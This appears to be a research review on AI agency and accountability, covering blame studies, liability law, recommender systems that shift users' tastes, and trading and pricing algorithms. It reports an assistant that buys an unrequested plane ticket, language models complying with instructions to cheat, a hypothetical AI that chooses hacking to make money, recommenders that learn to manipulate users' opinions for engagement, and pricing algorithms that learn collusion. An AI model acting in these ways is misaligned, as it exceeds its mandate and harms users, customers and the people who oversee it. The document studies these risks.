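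Giving a system more agency can make its operator's position worse, because the operator supervises the work instead of doing it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had not dealt adequately with the risk that they would stop paying attention.

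### An unwanted ticket to Japan

Shavit and colleagues give an example that combines several of these problems. A user asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. Instead of shopping locally, it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Each party can point to something another could have done:

- **The model's developer** could have made the model more reliable at following users' goals.
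- **The company that deployed the assistant** could have required approval before any purchase.
- **The user** could have refused to let unreliable software spend money.
- **The airline** could have required a human to confirm the booking.

Dividing blame can increase harm as well as leave the user with part of the loss. Suppose the ticket costs $1,500 and the assistant makes this mistake once in 10,000 purchases, so the average loss is 15 cents a purchase. An approval screen that prevented the mistake would cost the deployer 5 cents a purchase. A deployer that had to pay for the whole loss would add the screen. If it expected to pay only a quarter of the loss, or 3.75 cents a purchase, it would save money by leaving the screen out.

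Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They propose agreeing in advance on what careful developers, deployers and users should do, so that people can identify who fell short after an accident. The right division of responsibility depends on the setting. A doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a patient using one at home, where the app's maker might bear more.

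Philosophers have replied to Matthias in related ways. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several responsibility gaps, including gaps in blame, public explanation and people's active duty to prevent harm. They propose designing organisations as well as machines so that people understand their roles and can carry them out. Trystan Goetze (2022) argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for what their systems do even when they aren't to blame, somewhat as parents do for their children.

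Assigning duties in advance can settle who must compensate the user and who must fix the assistant. It doesn't make anyone to blame for an outcome that nobody could have foreseen, so Matthias's gap in blame may remain. For most victims, that gap probably matters less than compensation and prevention. The more serious weakness is that a duty is useful only if the person who has it has the power and information to fulfil it.

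### Cheating by setting a goal

Vague instructions can also weaken people's restraint before any harm occurs. For *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls. Participants earned from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reports to a simple program.

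| How participants gave their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The pattern was almost the same in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest, since a dial lets them ask for profit without saying "report a six". Their explanation links underspecification to harm through the user's behaviour rather than the machine's.

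The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues' main findings also held when they compared the size of the reported numbers, so the dial's design can't explain the whole difference.

In a later experiment with written instructions, about 25% of 390 participants asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more from language models than from people. But across this task and a similar one about tax evasion, the models complied with roughly 60–95% of instructions to cheat fully, compared with roughly 25–40% for human agents, who lost money if they refused. Adding an explicit ban to the end of each user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are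 now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

Delegating to people can also weaken restraint. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people chose human agents who would donate less on their behalf. The paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. The effect of delegation therefore depends on the task and on how people give instructions. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' study faced no audit or punishment, so the study shows what people ask for when nobody will hold them to account.

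### How people assign blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied the judgments people make after a harm. In one of their five experiments, about 160 people in Britain and the United States read that an AI system had hacked bank accounts. In the low-agency version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In the medium-agency version, the user told it only to make money, and it chose hacking. In the high-agency version, the AI decided by itself to seek power and wealth. Participants gave the user and the AI separate ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

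| AI's agency | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| High | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants shifted blame sharply from the user to the AI between the low-agency and medium-agency versions, but the user's conduct also changed, from ordering a crime to making an innocent request. Participants may have been reacting to the user's guilt as much as to the AI's independence. The user was innocent in both the medium-agency and high-agency versions, and the causal ratings did not differ significantly between those two.

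Other experiments in the series added more parties. When the story included a developer that had neglected safety testing, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. They rated the user as less causal than before, but their ratings of the AI barely changed. When the story instead divided the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's average blame at medium agency fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. Since the ratings did not have to add up to 100, participants could have blamed the new parties without blaming the user less. This is fairly direct evidence that adding parties can reduce the blame placed on an existing one, at least in a short fictional story.

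*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite shift. Across four experiments, about 1,800 people considered a story in which a bank employee and a teammate processed loans and something went wrong without a clear culprit. Participants held the employee more responsible, by 7 to 14 points out of 100, when the teammate was an AI rather than another human. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the employee, although nothing in the story suggested they had made the error.

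The two studies are compatible. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI teammate as having less autonomy than a human one, which helped explain the result. In Carro and Lagnado's medium and high conditions, participants read that the AI had chosen the crime. People seem to blame software more when they think it had a real choice. If so, a company could reduce its customers' blame by describing its product as independent, or push blame onto its staff by describing the same product as a mere assistant.

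### Workers who have to explain

Judgments about fictional banks don't show who is held accountable in real workplaces. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems. The six in healthcare received suggestions but made the final decisions. The five in management roles or under automated scheduling worked in settings where people followed the system by default and had to justify departing from it.

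Only the five bank workers had to defend decisions made by software, which approved or refused loans while they told the customers. One loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. He could not explain the refusal to the other. Two other workers described bankruptcies caused by medical events or natural disasters, and said the system did not seem to take those causes into account. They had few ways to add this information or change the result. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations where workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the AI.

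These workers resemble the people in Elish's crumple zone, though facing an angry customer is less serious than a criminal conviction. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, and each type of role came mostly from one kind of work, so the differences between roles may partly reflect banking rather than AI. Like MiDAS and Robodebt, the loan software had direct impact but otherwise little agency. The bank created the asymmetry by letting the software make decisions that staff had to explain, and could reduce it by letting staff see the software's reasons and correct its errors.

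### Courts and statutes

Courts and legislatures have so far given little support to the defence that a machine acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts and concerned a chatbot that only gave information, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat agents that take long series of actions.

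California went further with AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves other defences in place, so in the case of the ticket to Japan, the developer could still argue that the deployer caused the loss or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses unpredictability more directly. It treats software as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour makes the product defective and causes harm. This largely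 answers Matthias's example in which someone is injured. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules, which cover products placed on the market after that date.

However, the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It wouldn't help the user with the plane ticket or an applicant whom a bank wrongly refused, because their losses are purely financial, or PocketOS, because it lost business data. A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, but the EU has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani (2026) note in *The accountability vacuum*. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

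A California lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may test how far a developer's liability extends. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The case is less than three weeks old, so it shows only that a government is willing to hold a company answerable. If the outcome depends on foreseeability, the court may have to decide whether OpenAI needed to foresee this particular attack or only that poorly contained agents might do something similar.

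### Dogs, wolves and legal agents

Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain propose classifying AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals. According to Farrar, their scheme sorts systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone can be held accountable | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
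| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives wrong advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of people copy and change |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

The scheme usefully separates danger from accountability, which a single scale of agency tends to combine. The owners of Pomeranians and pit bulls remain liable, and pit bulls are regulated more strictly. Foxes are harder to control but cause limited harm. Wolves are the difficult class because a regulator may find nobody to sue.

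The wolf class could also leave the most careless companies with the least liability, if losing control of a system were enough to turn it into a wolf. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was easy to identify, and California has now sued it. Someone whose dangerous dog escapes is still its owner. A regulator would do better to reserve the class for systems whose makers and operators can't be found.

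In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) considers giving some systems a legal status of their own. Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Moral agency concerns an agent's intentions and inner motives. Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A company has legal agency even though philosophers disagree about whether it can be a moral agent, so in principle an AI system could also have legal agency without being a moral agent. Fourie classes this combination as controversial.

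Fourie thinks legal status for an AI system might become useful when the system behaves persistently and independently in ways that are hard to detect and that nobody can adequately attribute to a particular human decision. This status would add to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, not replace it. But Fourie leaves open how a court could punish such a system. A company can pay damages from its own assets, while an AI system would have only what someone gave it. Unless the law required insurance or kept the developer fully liable, a firm could give its agent legal status but almost no money to pay damages. The Harvard scheme is safer for victims whenever the system has an owner, and Fourie's proposal adds most in the rare cases where it has none.

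### Law, practice and judgment

The evidence that accountability weakens is strongest for people's judgments and conduct. Participants were more willing to seek dishonest gains when goals were vague, and they blamed the user less when a story included more parties. Even there, greater independence did not always reduce human responsibility. Participants still held negligent developers responsible and sometimes blamed a human more for having an AI teammate.

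Accountability sometimes falls on workers with little power, but Horizon and the loan software show that this can happen even when the system has very little agency. Neither the interviews nor the experiments measure how often victims receive an explanation or compensation. A study could compare how long customers wait for refunds after similar losses, such as mistaken purchases, when the agent asks for approval and when it doesn't.

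The law has not formally weakened. Moffatt, AB 316 and the EU directive all make it harder to escape liability by arguing that a system acted independently. It is still uncertain whether someone with a small financial loss, several possible defendants and no access to the system's records can use these rules in practice.

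## Evidence from recommender systems

Someone whose tastes or political feelings have shifted after a year of recommended videos may not notice the change and would struggle to prove its cause, whereas someone who receives an unwanted plane ticket knows that something went wrong. Chan and colleagues expected recommenders that plan further ahead to cause more of this slow harm. Recommenders are a good test of the idea because systems that plan over short and long periods can share the same catalogue, users and measure of success.

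### Two ways to choose the next video

A next-click recommender predicts how likely a user is to engage with each item it could show and puts the highest-scoring items first. Twitter's ranking worked roughly like this in April 2023. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023), it predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replies, retweets and staying on the tweet for at least two minutes.

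A long-horizon recommender uses reinforcement learning. It also receives a reward for each click, but its training gives part of the credit to earlier recommendations that made the click more likely. This requires a discount factor γ above 0, because at 0 only the current reward counts.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the cooking videos she sees, whatever she has watched before. At first she clicks on 20% of angry political videos, but each one she sees raises that figure by five percentage points, up to a limit of 60%.

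| Videos shown | Expected clicks if all are cooking | Expected clicks if all are political |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 16.2 |

The next-click recommender shows cooking every time because a cooking video has a 30% chance of a click and the alternative has 20%. A recommender that maximises clicks over thirty videos gets slightly fewer clicks at the start but 16.2 in total, compared with 9 for the next-click recommender.

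The result depends on her initial tastes. If she already clicks on 35% of political videos, the next-click recommender shows them too, and her tastes change just as much. A next-click recommender can therefore change people's tastes without any incentive to do so. The longer horizon matters when changing them reduces clicks at first.

### Incentives in simulations

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might make them easier to predict by changing what each person likes, or by driving away the people whose clicks are hard to guess.

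Training software to count only its immediate reward should keep it from responding to this incentive, and Krueger and colleagues tested whether it does. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its current reward by half a point and raised its next reward by one point. An agent that counted only the current reward should therefore not have cooperated, and agents trained with simple learning methods did not.

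Agents often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but the selection favoured copies whose earlier actions had increased their later rewards. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, also kept cooperating in three of five runs, even with γ set to 0.

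A company could create the same problem by accident. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run experiments comparing ranking algorithms to find those that keep users coming back. If a company repeatedly kept whichever algorithm retained the most users over several months, it might select for rankings that change people, even if each algorithm optimized only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it means that the time horizon of the development process matters as well as the program's.

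The researchers built a small news simulation in which seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so it also depended on capability. Users' interests changed under ordinary training as well, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation.

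In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied "user tampering", in which a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's opinions, which then affect later clicks and the reward. A system that learns from this whole chain could learn to tamper, though it won't necessarily do so.

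In one simulation, a recommender showed 30 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources to one of five kinds of user. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the others. Each article from the opposing side tended to raise users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It used about the first quarter of the session for inferring the user's politics, then mostly showed articles from the opposing side, and in the second half showed articles that the user now clicked on more often. It treated centrists differently because its recommendations could not change their opinions.

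This result depends heavily on the assumption that opposing views polarise people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report that field experiments with such content have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. Tampering also brought little benefit in the simulation. A crude policy that chose articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train a short-horizon version for comparison, so they could not isolate the effect of planning.

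*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) did make that comparison. Its simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them.

The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained versions with a broader objective that weighted the three scores equally.

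| Tastes used to value the chosen items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, broader objective | Long horizon, broader objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

When engagement was the only objective, the long-horizon recommender achieved 31% more engagement, but its recommendations were worthless on average by users' original tastes. The short-horizon recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. When the objective also counted changes in taste, the long-horizon version protected users' earlier tastes better than any other version. Whether planning worsened or reduced the harm therefore depended on whether the objective counted changes in taste.

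Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the incentive to change users would affect what reinforcement learning does, and they warn that real settings may differ. Original tastes are an imperfect standard, since a person who comes to love opera hasn't necessarily been harmed. The simulation shows that a longer horizon can increase changes in taste, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

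### What companies have disclosed

There is little public evidence about long-horizon recommenders, and it is fairly old. The material Chan and colleagues cited on reinforcement-learning recommenders at Meta, YouTube and Spotify dates from 2019 to 2021. Carroll and colleagues also report that work led by YouTube and Meta significantly improved performance in real products.

These sources support the claim that the technique has been used outside the laboratory. They do not establish how many recommendations are made with it today, what reward it maximises or over how long a period. One of the Facebook papers that Kasirzadeh and Evans cite is about how often to deliver a product, not what to put at the top of a feed.

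Two other platforms used short-sighted ranking, according to public descriptions. Twitter's 2023 algorithm scored individual tweets, and Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted how long someone would watch each video and whether they would like it or comment. Either company may have changed its methods since.

### Experiments on real feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated both sets without knowing which was which.

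The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the others, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings typically vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading them, by 0.17. Overall, readers wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the others, but they wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18.

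This is good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want from political content. Reranking the tweets by users' stated wishes had its own drawback, because it reduced anger and partisanship mainly by removing tweets from the other side. The study also measured effects at only one moment, so it could not show whether anyone's attitudes changed for long.

Other researchers changed people's feeds and measured the effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds (*Reranking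 partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025).

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of alternative rankings, used a browser extension to apply five of them to Facebook, Reddit and X at once.

All four projects measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party, often relative to warmth towards one's own. The temperatures in the table come from a scale on which people rate their feelings from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

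| Experiment | Participants | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, chronological feed | More than 20,000 on Facebook alone | Up to three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Seven weeks | None detected from switching the algorithm on or off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Ten days, including three without changes | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts; 2.48 degrees colder with more |
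| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Six months | Gap between feelings towards the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

Other Meta experiments from 2020 removed reshared posts, reduced content from like-minded sources or took out political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation either.

The null results are evidence against large, quickly reversible effects, but they don't show that the algorithms had no influence. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one adopted more conservative views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches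 an algorithm off, as Meta's did, could miss a lasting effect of this kind.

The finding matters here because a feed produced a lasting change that its users had not asked for, although a shift towards conservative opinions is not a harm in itself. The feed did not need to plan ahead to do this, because the delayed effect came from users' own choices about whom to follow.

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the targeted posts made up about 11% of the average feed at the start. Moving them down cut people's exposure to them by 91% and made people less angry and sad while scrolling, though the researchers found no significant emotional effects in the survey afterwards. They also found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. A platform may therefore be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement, although a larger study might have detected a small drop.

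Stray and colleagues found a significant but very small reduction (0.027 standard deviations) in their main index of polarisation, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Only three of the ten outcomes they had chosen in advance changed significantly. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

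Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If outsiders could increase time on X by rearranging its posts, X's own ranking was probably not maximising that time very well. The simulations assume a recommender that is effective at increasing engagement, which real ones may not be.

### Planning horizon or a poor proxy

The harms researchers have documented do not clearly correlate with how far ahead a system plans. Some of the best evidence of harmful selection comes from Twitter in 2023, when its published method scored one tweet at a time. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* also supports this conclusion.

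The 2025 paper reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalised ranking with rewards for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme material. Ranking by popularity does not require long-term planning.

YouTube, by contrast, reportedly used reinforcement learning. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers there step by step. The contrast is only suggestive, because the studies measured different harms and outsiders don't know how far ahead YouTube's system planned.

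A recommender that ranks by a poor proxy can therefore cause harm without planning ahead. Even small effects could matter on a large platform, and Facebook had almost three billion users when Chan and colleagues wrote. Most experiments change only a few people's feeds, so they don't measure what happens when writers learn that angry posts reach more readers. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect than the one they tested. Writers can adapt this way whether or not the recommender plans ahead.

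The claim that a longer planning horizon adds to the harm remains plausible, mainly because of Carroll and colleagues' simulation. None of these field experiments tested it, because they compared a platform's ranking with a chronological feed or with different content and did not vary the recommender's planning horizon.

A platform could directly test whether planning contributes to changes in users' tastes by randomly assigning users to recommenders with the same model, catalogue and engagement signals but different discount factors. After several months, everyone would spend some time on the same neutral feed, so that the platform could compare changes in what they clicked on and what they said they wanted. Another group could receive random recommendations throughout, to show how tastes drift without a recommender. If tastes changed more in the long-horizon group than in the short-horizon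 group, planning would be contributing. If they changed equally in both, the engagement proxy would be the more likely cause.

A simple comparison would need about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.027 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. That sample is large for an academic study but very small for a large platform. To measure effects on writers, the platform would have to assign whole communities, rather than individuals, to each group.

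Internal records would also help, especially the reward, the discount factor, the predicted value of each recommendation and the criteria for choosing between versions of the algorithm. A series of recommendations with low predicted engagement now but high predicted value later, followed by a change in the user's tastes, would resemble the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. But a recommender that gradually introduced someone to jazz would produce the same pattern, so researchers would also have to ask users whether they welcomed the change.

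Outsiders can rarely get such data. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (CSMaP, 2025) notes that real-world experiments on platform features generally require the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Browser extensions let researchers study some questions without that collaboration by reordering or replacing the posts a person sees, but they cannot change how far ahead the platform's own recommender plans.

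## Evidence from trading and pricing algorithms

Economists can test pricing algorithms in simulated markets, where they set each algorithm's objective, memory and planning horizon. Regulators can reconstruct accidents in real markets almost second by second. The programs range from one with hardly any agency to software that works out its own pricing strategy.

### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because one server was running code the company had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

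The program at fault split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When orders carrying that switch arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it had no working counter.

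In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices too.

People had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on controlling access to markets.

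The program chose no methods and made no plans, and without its counter it was not even pursuing the simple goal of filling an order. It still caused harm because its impact was direct and very fast.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points in minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Two regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. The sequence of events below follows their summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

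| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | In an already nervous market, a mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose software trades very rapidly, sell about 2,000 contracts that they had recently bought; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but buy only about 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7% |
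| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many firms stop trading individual shares; some shares change hands for a penny, others for $100,000 |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price and time. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000, although no new buyer had arrived. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same fund group had made a similar sale earlier, using some manual trading and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

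*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined E-mini transactions account by account. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The relationship between their holdings and the price did not change significantly as the market fell. They apparently made the crash worse by trading as they usually did. The official account drew on an early version of the study, so the two are not fully independent.

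How much the fund's program mattered is still in dispute. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the fund made less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. These figures weaken the official account less than they seem to, because high-frequency traders bought about as much as they sold, whereas the fund only sold. Between 2:32 and 2:45 it sold about 35,000 contracts, more than the 30,000 by which longer-term investors' total sales exceeded their purchases.

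American authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders without intending to complete them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016, but the plea did not establish what caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed every order at millisecond precision and thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders had caused it. They found the official explanation consistent with the data. They also found that reports of trades in a major share fund ran increasingly late as the crash began, but could not tell whether this delay was a cause or a symptom.

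Menkveld and Yueshen suggest another cause in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Some traders normally keep prices aligned across markets by buying in one and selling in another. When they stopped, a large seller had to rely on the few buyers in its own market. These explanations can all be partly true, and they can't be tested by rerunning the day without the fund, Sarao or the late data.

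### How algorithms learn to keep prices high

Knight's software and the fund's program followed fixed rules. In learned collusion, pricing algorithms trained only to maximise profit learn to set high prices without being told to cooperate. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. It used Q-learning, the form of reinforcement learning that Krueger and colleagues also tested.

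Two simulated firms sold similar products, and an algorithm set each firm's price:

1. Each algorithm chose one of 15 prices. It knew only the two prices from the previous period, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations.
2. The simulation calculated how much each firm sold and earned.
3. Each algorithm revised its estimate of how valuable that price was in that situation: new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + γ × best estimate for the next situation). Here α sets the speed of learning, and the discount factor γ is usually 0.95.
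4. The algorithms chose many prices at random early on, and fewer as time passed.
5. The run ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

The algorithms typically gained 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, a punishment that nobody had programmed. Both prices then returned gradually to their old level after about five to seven periods. The algorithm that undercut usually lost more profit than it gained.

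The experiment's demand and cost figures show why the punishment works.

| Prices | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both firms charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 0.223 each |
| Both firms charge the cartel price, 1.93 | 0.337 each |
| One firm cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93 | 0.412 for the first, 0.201 for the second |

Undercutting immediately raises profit by 0.074. A single period of competitive prices afterwards costs 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting at γ = 0.95, so undercutting is unprofitable. At γ = 0.35, even a permanent return to competitive prices would cost only 0.062, so undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they lowered γ to 0.35, the algorithms' share of the extra cartel profit fell from more than 80% to about 16%. The share rose slightly at still lower values of γ, which the theory does not predict. In this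 experiment, a longer planning horizon greatly increased the harm to customers.

### Petrol stations, language models and traders

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after apparently adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. In a 2020 version of the study, the estimated increase was 28% and began about a year after both had adopted.

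Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain this pattern, because stations without competitors would have benefited from it too. The delay is also consistent with the algorithms learning. But the researchers could not inspect the software, and two neighbouring stations may have bought it from the same supplier. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that it does so by learning to punish.

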